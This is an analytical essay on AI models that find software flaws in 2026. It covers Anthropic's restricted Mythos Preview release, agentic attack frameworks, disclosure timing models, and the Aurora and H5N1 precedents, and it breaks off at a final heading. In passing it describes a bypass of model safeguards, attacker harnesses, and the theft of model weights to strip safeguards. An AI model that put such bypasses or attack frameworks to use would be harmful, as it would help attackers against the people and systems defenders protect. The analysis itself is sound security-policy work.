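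Schneier doubted a step change for a different reason. He thought many smaller models were just as capable. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, collects similar findings, including one experiment in which cheap open-weight models found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. This is a good argument against Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't support waiting, because if cheap models can do the same work, attackers don't have to wait for a copy of Mythos Preview.

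### No new kind of attack

Richard Horne, the head of the UK NCSC, made the best-known version of the sceptics' case in April, when he told Sky News that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". He did not then consider AI a national security threat. Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox, where the model found many flaws but none of a new kind.

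Infosecurity Magazine's July opinion piece *Agentic AI will Supercharge Cyber Threats. But Not the Way You Think* argues more generally that attackers have always probed for weaknesses and looked for ways round controls, and that AI agents do the same things faster and without a break. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the UK NCSC likewise expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not to change what hostile actors want.

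If the claim is right, defenders don't need a new kind of security. Identity checks, separate networks and tested backups work against a known method whether a person or an AI uses it. Money spent on "AI-proof" products would probably do less good.

Horne still asked organisations to act with "10 times urgency", and in the same interview he called models such as Mythos Preview "warning shots". He said the models could "do the work of a huge number of people in an instant", and that the time for applying critical patches was coming down from days to minutes. In his view, the models changed how much work could be done, even though the methods stayed the same.

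Cheaper attacks can create new victims even if nobody discovers a new technique. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a small firm takes a skilled attacker two days and brings in $500 on average. Anyone who can make more than $250 a day from other targets will leave the firm alone, and this is partly why it is safe. If an agent can make the same attempt for $20, with the same methods and the same average return, the firm becomes worth attacking, and so does every firm like it.

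In a post quoted by Nick R.J., Bobby Holley of Mozilla wrote that Mozilla had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that humans can find and the model cannot. A tool that can cheaply do everything the best human researchers can do is a large change, even if it never goes beyond them. Holley thought this would help defenders most in the long run.

### Old weaknesses and the attacks since September

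Schmitter argues that the debate over Mythos Preview distracts from flaws that companies have known about for months. The attacks she cites don't require a frontier model. In late April 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters used a known vulnerability to break into Canvas, a teaching platform, exposing 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. Eight days later the group used the same flaw again, because nobody had fixed it. She also cites Operation HookedWing, a campaign that ran for four years against more than 500 organisations with hardly any change in tactics.

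The UK NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes gives the sceptics less support than it seems to. The figure describes where attackers got in, not how old the weakness was. An attacker who uses a zero-day in a company's website, for example, still comes in through a public-facing application, which is one of the four routes. The figure also covers the year to August 2026, before most of the AI-run attacks that the agency went on to describe.

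That description comes from the UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November post by Dave Chismon and two colleagues. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which were written for authorised security testing. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent one, Artex, and it was reportedly used in the October break-in at the European Commission.

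Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, quotes the agency's view that attackers can now work quickly, persistently and cheaply by combining AI hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks connect a model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans steps, runs the tools against a target and uses the results to decide what to try next. The resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models, so some of the attackers may have been using commercial models.

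The attackers looked for easy ways in, using passwords and keys that programmers had accidentally left in shared code, default passwords, services with no login, badly configured cloud systems, and weak APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the tools also tried lists of easily guessed passwords. The UK NCSC found no new flaws among these weaknesses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers weren't using known software vulnerabilities either. Even so, some victims suffered downtime, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold from which a person or an agent could continue the attack.

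The size of the rise is unclear. UA.News reports "several" incidents, which suggests a low starting point. The security firm Infrawatch found the frameworks running on 8,105 hosts, but some of those may belong to legitimate testers. But other companies describe the same pattern. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* cites reports from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks of agents that test passwords and adapt within minutes. The security company CrowdStrike says a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents in attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, ITPro reports.

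The sceptics can fairly cite these attacks as evidence. Free software and cheap models were enough to break into real networks, so an organisation that spent the summer worrying about when criminals would get an equivalent of Mythos Preview was worrying about the wrong thing. Attackers could already exploit leaked keys and default passwords, which left defenders no time to prepare. The agencies repeatedly recommended faster patching, but that does not stop an attacker who logs in with a valid password. Some of their other advice would have helped, such as taking systems off the internet and putting identity checks in front of those left online. The UK NCSC thought that basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

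By the autumn, the attacks had also confirmed ASD's July warning about harnesses. Attackers can automate attacks without a withheld model. Someone who already runs a framework can probably swap in a better model when one appears, so a new open-weight model could reach active attackers soon after its release.

The November account cannot show whether these attackers could also find and exploit zero-days, as Mythos Preview did. They may have lacked the skill, or they may not have needed it while default passwords still worked. The evidence is also skewed towards attacks that defenders notice. The frameworks send so much traffic that they are easy to detect, and the UK NCSC warned that later versions may be stealthier. A careful group with a zero-day might never have appeared in the agency's reports.

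The autumn's attacks are reason enough for an organisation to revoke leaked keys and change default passwords this week. The case for starting slower work early, such as replacing old control systems, still depends heavily on how soon attackers will be able to find and exploit new flaws themselves.

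## The case for giving defenders access first

A developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws can sell it to everyone, keep it to itself, or let defenders use it first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. On 7 April, it argued that others, perhaps including developers less careful about safety, would soon have similar models. It wanted the people who maintain critical software to spend the time until then finding and fixing flaws. It would widen access once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

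Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met Anthropic a week later. He called "working with defenders first" the responsible path because it gave people protecting critical systems a head start, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). Ireland's NCSC had also thought that restricted access left defenders with the advantage for now. IAPS favoured early access too, but wanted more defenders to have it, and proposed a second Glasswing for operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in power grids, water plants and factories.

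### What has to go right

Withholding a model gives defenders time only if attackers cannot get that model, or an equally capable one, elsewhere. The time is useful only if the right people have the model. IAPS worried most about volunteers who maintain open-source software. Mythos Preview costs five times as much to run as Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, so an independent researcher is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in a project that pays little or nothing for reports. Brokers, criminals and governments may pay much more for the same flaw. IAPS suggested that the US government pay for finding and fixing flaws in critical open-source code, as a German programme does.

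People have to check what the model finds. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. If the rest are like those reviewers had already checked, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, but someone still has to examine each one and write it up for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't design patches fast enough.

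By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had another 827 still to report. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the usual 90 days for preparing a fix remained, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work are overloaded. The first reason should have mattered much less by September, five months after the launch, but the security company VulnCheck then counted only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of all the findings.

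That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not yet sent them most of the findings. Counting only the findings they received is fairer, but the share fixed is still very low. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the May figure at 97 confirmed fixes for 1,596 findings of all severities, or 6%. In VulnCheck's count, 2,096 reported findings had no confirmed fix, so the 202 fixes make up about 9% of the findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. But publishing those details before the fixes arrive would help attackers.

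A published patch can put users at risk until they install it, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and work out the flaw. IAPS cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed use in an attack fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and the great majority are never used. Still, 20 hours is very little time for a factory to install a patch. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations, also cited by IAPS, only 15% patched their operational technology monthly or more often. Nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and nearly half named downtime.

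A plant that patches once a quarter might run for three months with a flaw that the patch has revealed. Whether this leaves the plant worse off depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic expects they would once they have comparable models, and in that case it is better to publish the patch early. The answer is less obvious for obscure control software that attackers might have ignored for years. The operator can reduce the danger by taking the equipment off the internet before the patch comes out.

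The last step is wider access, which needs effective safeguards. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. In May it said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. When it opened its three tiers of cyber access in October, security professionals still had to qualify.

### Firefox and the thirteen firms

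Firefox is the best example of the plan working. The count rose from 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 to 271 fixed with Mythos Preview's help, although this was not a controlled experiment and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The plan needs a developer like Mozilla, which owns the code, employs people who can judge a report and write a fix, and makes a browser that mostly updates itself. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days. That would require developers to find old flaws faster than they write new ones in all the software people use, most of which is not maintained like Firefox.

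Owning the code may matter as much as having the best model. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a code-scanning tool to businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers to do it.

Public records of software flaws allow a broader test. When a software maker or researcher discloses a flaw, the flaw normally gets an entry in an international catalogue, with a date and the affected vendor's name. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used these records to compare 13 firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The 13 were the launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk counted each firm's monthly disclosures from October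 2025 to September 2026, six months before the launch and six months after, and measured how much more disclosures had grown for the Glasswing members than for the Chinese firms.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose members go from 100 disclosures to 240 while the comparison firms go from 10 to 12. The comparison firms' disclosures grew by a fifth, so the expected figure for members without the programme is 120. The programme therefore doubled members' disclosures, from 120 to 240. The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the programme.

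Mosk estimated that access raised members' disclosures by about 120%, adding some 36 per firm per month to an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier number. When Mosk repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if access caused the increase.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, though, because they are smaller and Chinese law makes them report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. Mosk therefore also compared members with 26 large firms from other countries and found a much smaller increase of about 40%, which could be due to chance. That comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it covers only two months after the launch. The difference from the Chinese firms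 was also still growing during those months, so the short period probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

Credited finds by members' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. This is the clearest sign that the model was responsible, but those finds account for only about a third of the increase. Reports to the same firms by outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled. Some outsiders may have been using public AI models on famous products, and the comparison with Chinese products corrects for this only if researchers were just as eager to examine those. The 120% figure may therefore include more than the effect of access.

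The results also bear on Schneier's claim in the same post that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk cites a test in which CAISI, the American government evaluator, measured how well models turn flaws into working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. Schneier was writing about finding flaws, not exploiting them, so he could be right about the easier flaws and still understate the capability members had.

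Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed vendors, who fixed flaws reported through one large disclosure programme at least about as fast as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that vendors both fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk measured an increase of roughly 470 disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Most of the backlog, where delays would be worst, does not appear in the public records.

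The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because members disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. If a firm discloses 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers use two each year, the share halves but its customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk accepts this explanation and does not claim that Glasswing prevented attacks. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months, and there are so few zero-days that even a big drop would be hard to detect.

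The result is still useful. Publishing twice as many flaws could have given attackers twice as many openings. There is no evidence that it did, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

### When to release, as a game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player game to study how long defenders should have a new AI model to themselves. An AI developer moves first by announcing when it will release the model. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few newly introduced vulnerabilities for 48 one-week rounds. The developer can release the model to both at once, give it to the defender W weeks early, or withhold it from both.

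The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it. Each player tries one step a week, and the chance of success depends on the player's AI model. Each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender takes one unit of damage multiplied by the share of machines without the patch. After the defender ships a patch, another 11% of machines install it each week, so full coverage takes about nine weeks.

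The developer wants to maximise

U(W) = u(W) − c × W,

where u(W) is the defender's welfare (minus the expected damage and the cost of the defender's own work) and c is what the developer loses for each week it holds the model back.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, gives these averages:

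| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The better model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it helps the attacker more. If both have it, the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks ahead. The table leaves out luck and the attacker's shortcut through the patch, which the full game includes, but it shows why the analysis focuses on the gap between the two sides rather than on how good the model is. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and hardly changed the defender's welfare.

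With two vulnerabilities, the developer does best by giving the defender 24 weeks of early access. Attacks then happen in 27% of weeks, compared with 34% after an immediate public release. With one vulnerability, the best wait is typically 12 weeks, after which the drawbacks of waiting longer outweigh the added protection. Counted from 7 April, 24 weeks ended on 22 September, two weeks before Anthropic opened its new access tiers. That timing is a coincidence, and the model's weeks correspond only roughly to calendar time, according to the paper.

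The inputs don't justify such precise answers. Nobody has measured how often Mythos Preview writes a working patch in a week. The probabilities are estimates made from test results by five simulated security experts, all of them the same OpenAI model with different instructions. When the estimates were varied by as much as the five disagreed, early access for the defender still came out best in 95% of runs for Mythos Preview. But five copies of one model can easily share a mistake, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than their disagreement.

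The cost of delay is also an assumption. There is no public estimate of it, and the value was chosen from the range in which a limited wait is the best policy. A developer that loses more by waiting would choose a shorter wait or none. The developer in the game also counts every unit of damage to the defender as its own loss, which is a generous assumption about AI companies.

The game leaves out some features of real releases. Its only defender has the model, so it doesn't represent companies left without access. It also has only one developer, so no competitor can release an equal model in week five. In the game, public release gives the attacker the model's full abilities, whereas OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely with refusals and monitoring. If such safeguards hold, a broad release could help many more defenders than Glasswing did, but the game can't be used to compare the two approaches.

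The argument that defenders have a longer task than attackers is more robust than the 168-day figure. Because defenders have more to do, giving both sides the same tools does not produce equal results. In the paper's sensitivity tests, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's skills did. A programme that gives software makers a model for finding flaws, but no help with testing, therefore helps with the wrong part of the job.

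### Companies left outside

Two weeks after the launch, Mathias Fuchs of the security company InfoGuard argued in *Anthropic’s “Claude Mythos”* (Fuchs, 2026) that Glasswing creates a "two-tier economy". He wrote that only selected large companies can use the model to defend themselves, while attackers may find comparable tools elsewhere. He thought small and medium-sized firms would lose the most.

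This objection is fairly weak for software they buy. A dental practice needs Microsoft to have the model far more than it needs its own access, because it could not fix Windows even with the model. It receives the patches whether or not it is a member. Its problem is installing them, and access to Mythos Preview would not help much with that.

The objection is much stronger for software that companies wrote themselves. Fuchs gives the example of an in-house application from 2007 that managers have been meaning to replace for years. No Glasswing member will ever patch it, so its owner gets no benefit from the programme but will face the same attackers once they have a similar model. Anthropic replies that public models already find many flaws, and in May it offered qualifying customers the instructions and supporting software that it and its partners had built for Mythos Preview. This helps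 companies whose programmers know the old application, but many companies will have nobody left who does.

Vendors outside Glasswing may have had some help from independent researchers who shifted to their code. Many independent researchers earn money by finding flaws in other companies' products, and Glasswing members were now finding the flaws in their products themselves. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. The benefit is small, because the drop amounts to about one flaw every two years for researchers who had mostly worked on members' code. Part of the drop may have started before the launch.

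Excluding Chinese companies has a drawback for everyone else too. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers to build networks of infected devices. A company can patch all its American software and still be attacked from thousands of these routers. Anthropic has reasons for its ban that are unrelated to Glasswing, but the ban prevents the makers of some heavily attacked products from using the best tool for fixing them.

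### Can the model be contained?

The plan also assumes that only the chosen organisations can use the model, and reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview have cast doubt on that. If an outsider uses a member's account, Anthropic can close it and review what the person did. It can do neither if someone copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the thief can also remove the safeguards. IAPS wanted Congress to work with the industry on protecting weights and the data centres that hold them.

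Wider access makes leaks harder to prevent. When Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200, it partly answered the complaint about exclusion, but also gave more employees and contractors a login that someone could steal or lend. In the release game, a leak in week four ends the defender's head start that week, at least against whoever has the leaked model.

A leak would not undo the patches that members had already shipped. One intruder with a borrowed account is also much less dangerous than a public release, which would give every criminal group access at once. So imperfect containment is a reason to work quickly and watch accounts closely, but it does not show that Anthropic should have sold the model to everyone in April.

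### The software around the model

Even perfect containment restricts only the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that much of the ability to attack comes from the harness, the software around a model. They put a very small open-weight model in a harness and had it look for flaws they had planted in a test program. The complete system found all of them, but without the hand-built parts, the model found few or none.

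The experiment shows that when a whole system is tested, its builders' skill can be mistaken for the model's. It does not show that a small model with good software can match Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, because the researchers planted the flaws and the hand-built parts contained much of the knowledge needed to find them. Attackers would need that knowledge too, or someone willing to publish it. Better software can also make a strong model more capable, so withholding the strong model from attackers still limits what they can do.

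Riegler and colleagues accept this. They call restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient, and want evaluators to test complete systems. They would make whoever controls the system responsible for assessing the danger. In their experiment, that was the party that built the software around the model. They also criticise the US government's handling of an episode in June, when an export-control order led Anthropic to disable two newer models for all its customers. According to Anthropic, the cause was a way to bypass the safeguards that largely amounted to asking a model to read code and fix its flaws. Defenders make the same request every day, and there was no agreed way to measure how much the bypass added to what public models could already do.

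The defender's lead of a week and a half in the table above assumes that the attacker gets no more out of Opus 4.6 than the simulated experts guessed. An attacker who builds better software around that older model could make up the time without access to Mythos Preview.

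## Whether announcing a capability helps attackers

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, attackers could learn what the model could do, even though Anthropic could keep most of them from using it. The cyber agencies treated the announcement as a warning and told organisations to start work. A hostile government could take it as encouragement, because it showed that AI hacking works and that money spent on copying it would probably pay off. People disagree about which effect is larger and whether a developer can warn defenders without giving attackers much help.

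### Ideas, data and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He separates *data hazards*, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from *idea hazards*, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. He gives the example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a capable team needs. Even demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to copy it successfully.

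Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which can arise even when the information is already in print. There are many ways to do harm, and an adversary has to work out which are best. Public discussion of one of them can shorten that search. Security advice has the same drawback, since attackers can read a warning about unsupported equipment as easily as its owners can, though in that case the attackers probably already knew about the weakness.

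Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A company that announces a model and refuses to sell it may likewise convince rivals that the model is worth copying.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to measure them. An announcement's effect depends on what the rival already believed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign agency would have to spend $20 million to try to build a matching system, and would value it at $50 million if it worked. The project is worth starting if the chance of success is above 40%. If the agency put the chance at 25%, it would not start, but a demonstration that raised its estimate to 90% would change its decision. If it already put the chance at 60%, it would start without the demonstration.

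The large AI developers probably had few such doubts left by April 2026. OpenAI expanded its own cyber access programme about a week after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests the work was already under way. Criminal groups and smaller states, which may follow AI research less closely, are more likely to have learnt something from it.

The capability might not have stayed secret for long even without an announcement. Writing about military research, Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to hide weapons more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's, so if it gets further ahead, its secrets just leak sooner. If AI is similar, most of the danger comes from building the model, and keeping quiet afterwards prevents little of it.

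### What an attacker learns at each level of detail

An announcement can give away a little or a lot:

| Published detail | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| That it can be done | A reason to try | A reason to start slow repairs early |
| By what kind of model | A better idea of what to build or buy | A rough idea of who could match it |
| At what cost | An estimate of which victims would be profitable | A sense of which systems are newly worth attacking |
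| Against which flaw | A target that works until people patch it | The chance to patch or isolate that system |

In its April announcement, Anthropic disclosed that the capability existed, that a general-purpose language model had it, and a price per token. It withheld the details of unpatched flaws, and the hashes it published for many of them do not reveal where the flaws are. Its claim that the model had found serious flaws in every major browser and operating system gives attackers some indication of where to look, but they have always searched that software for flaws.

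Cost may be the most underrated item on the list. UNIAN reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in five hours for $50. A criminal who assumed that such an attack would cost thousands of dollars might now consider smaller targets. He still couldn't buy the version that AISI tested, so the figure is a better guide to what he could expect from a future open-weight model than to what he can do today.

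Details about a particular flaw are the most dangerous in the short run, and security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish them.

### How long to keep a software flaw secret

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats disclosure as a matter of timing. A policymaker, such as the American coordination centre CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and decides how long to wait before making it public. The vendor decides when to release a patch. Attackers may find the flaw on their own during the wait. If none of them does, they all learn of it when it is disclosed.

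The vendor pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the damage, so the vendor tends to work too slowly. A deadline gives it a reason to hurry. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch finished in t weeks costs $100,000/t, because rushed work is expensive. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who find it do $1,000 of damage a week. If the flaw becomes public before it is patched, the damage rises to $16,000 a week. The vendor bears a quarter of the damage through lost business, and a patch protects everyone at once.

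| Policy | Vendor ships the patch | Cost of the patch | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose immediately | Week 5 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Disclose after 10 weeks | Week 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Never disclose | Week 20 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor ships the fix in week 20, when another week's delay would save it about $250 in development and cost it $250 in damage. With a ten-week deadline, it ships just in time, because one week of public exposure would cost it $4,000. Immediate disclosure produces the fastest fix, but it exposes the vendor's customers for five weeks to every attacker who reads about the flaw.

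The best deadline depends on how much it costs to patch quickly and how much damage attackers do in the meantime. In this example, if AI tools helped attackers find secret flaws often enough to raise the damage to $4,000 a week, the best deadline would fall from ten weeks to five. Cheaper patching would also shorten it.

In practice, waiting periods also have to leave users time to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues say that the usual 90 days protects users only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

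*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models attackers who weigh whether an attack is worth the effort, which the earlier *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* does not. In the later model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day takes attackers little effort, because they will then attack anyway and secrecy protects few people. By that reasoning, AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws by making the search easier, provided that enough users install the patches.

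Keeping a single flaw secret until a disclosure deadline makes sense because one vendor can fix it and already knows about it. No vendor can patch an AI's ability to find flaws, so thousands of organisations have to repair their own systems. If a developer keeps that ability secret for ten weeks, most of them lose ten weeks they could have spent on repairs.

Disclosing a capability also helps attackers less than disclosing a flaw. An attacker can exploit a flaw after reading a full description of it, but would still need a comparable model to use what they read about Mythos Preview. The jump in damage that the table shows for immediate disclosure should therefore be much smaller for a capability. A sensible policy would be to announce the capability early and keep each flaw secret until its patch is ready, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

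A developer could also warn the people at risk privately. The American government tried this with power companies in 2007.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator by computer command in a test for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A generator has to spin in step with the grid it feeds. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the testers repeatedly opened the breaker connecting it to the grid and closed it out of step, until the mechanical stress damaged the machine. Utilities had known for years that reconnecting a generator out of step was dangerous, as Francis (2011) told a transmission company's customers in *NERC Aurora Alert Update*. The test drew attention to the possibility that someone might do it deliberately and remotely.

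DHS held an invitation-only meeting with utilities, according to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*. On 21 June the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes the grid's reliability standards, issued an advisory. A video of the test then leaked, CNN broadcast it, and Congress held a hearing in October.

How many utilities acted depends on what counts as acting. *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2008), the record of a second hearing that May, includes two figures from NERC. The first was that 75% of the transmission grid had taken action or was doing so. NERC's later survey put 94% of the short- and medium-term measures as complete or in progress. But utilities could answer only "complete", "in progress" or "not performing", so one that had barely begun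 could count towards the 94%.

Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, interviewed more than 20 utilities, usually for six to eight hours each. None had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted it very differently, and all asked for more technical information. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* reports that Tim Roxey of NERC later conceded that the advisory's writers hadn't had all the engineering details and that "there was a lot of confusion".

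NERC and government experts took more than three years to assemble a technical library. In October 2010 NERC told about 1,900 organisations to assess the danger and report their progress every six months, but it could not punish them merely for failing to install protection. By 2013 only two utilities were installing the hardware that would stop such an attack, according to Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*. The people who wrote it worked on those two projects, so they were hardly neutral. They put the price at less than a few thousand dollars per device. In 2014 Control Global's *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response* said that the industry had still done little beyond paper studies.

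Better information alone might not have persuaded utilities to install the protective devices. Many thought the test was unrealistic or feared the devices would cut power by mistake. The Power Magazine article also argues that NERC gave utilities a reason not to install them, because the protected equipment could then come under more regulation. A 2013 survey by two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Markey, found similar reluctance over Stuxnet, a computer worm. Of the investor-owned utilities that responded, 91% said they followed the mandatory measures against it, but only 21% said they followed the voluntary ones.

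The case therefore only partly supports the agencies of 2026. The test led every utility that FERC interviewed to take some action. If the laboratory had kept quiet, many might have continued to treat out-of-step connection as an accident to avoid, without considering that an attacker could cause it. But the confidential warning gave few details, which left engineers unsure what to do, and most utilities stopped well short of installing the hardware fix.

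The need for secrecy also made it harder to require a fix, according to FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher. He said an advisory was quick but voluntary, while a mandatory standard could take years, and the public process for writing one would reveal the weakness to attackers before anyone had to fix it.

Some of the withheld material came out anyway. In 2014 someone asked DHS for documents on Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies that was unrelated to the generator test. DHS released about 840 pages, mostly on the test, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request*. All but several pages were harmless, according to Control Global's *Aurora and DHS*. In Bostrom's terms, those few pages added data to an idea that had been public for seven years.

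### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

The bird flu virus H5N1 does not spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it spread readily between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans, and that five mutations were enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The idea was now public, and the dispute that followed was about the data on the specific mutations and how the laboratories had produced them.

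The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn and recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out some of the details. The recommendation became public on 20 December. Devitt (2012), in *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*, calls it unprecedented. Participants at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization early in 2012 favoured publication instead. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the two researchers expected their work to help with vaccines and with monitoring new flu strains.

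The NSABB changed its mind after reading revised versions. On 30 March it announced its recommendation to publish both papers, Fouchier's after further revision. According to Medical Xpress' *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012), the US government agreed on 20 April, having concluded that the findings were useful and posed little risk to national security. The timeline in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) gives publication dates of 2 May for Kawaoka's paper and 22 June for Fouchier's, nine months after the Malta conference.

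Even the NSABB, the board that wanted to cut the papers, thought the research was a valuable warning. It wrote that the experiments had confirmed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals and so might cause a pandemic (NSABB, 2012). If the researchers had said nothing, health officials could have gone on hoping that the virus could not become transmissible between mammals.

But the warning was of little use to some defenders without the data. A laboratory that monitors viruses from poultry can't look out for the dangerous mutations without a list of them, and that list would also help someone who wanted to make the virus. The utilities similarly needed engineering details after the Aurora test.

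Companies can follow most of the advice that cyber agencies gave in 2026, such as disconnecting old servers or replacing unsupported ones, without knowing how Mythos Preview would break into their systems. Only the people who write the patches need the details of each flaw, and AI companies can share those privately. AI companies can therefore withhold more data than the flu researchers could, with less harm to defenders.

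Holding back data makes a claim harder to judge. *Science versus Spin* (2012) traces how Fouchier's public statements misrepresented his study. Experts eventually concluded that the virus had become much less deadly as it became airborne, so people had spent months arguing about a more dangerous virus than the one the laboratory had made. An exaggerated announcement can increase attackers' interest as well as frighten defenders. Anthropic's unchecked count of zero-days carried the same risk in April.

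### Signs that an announcement sped up attackers

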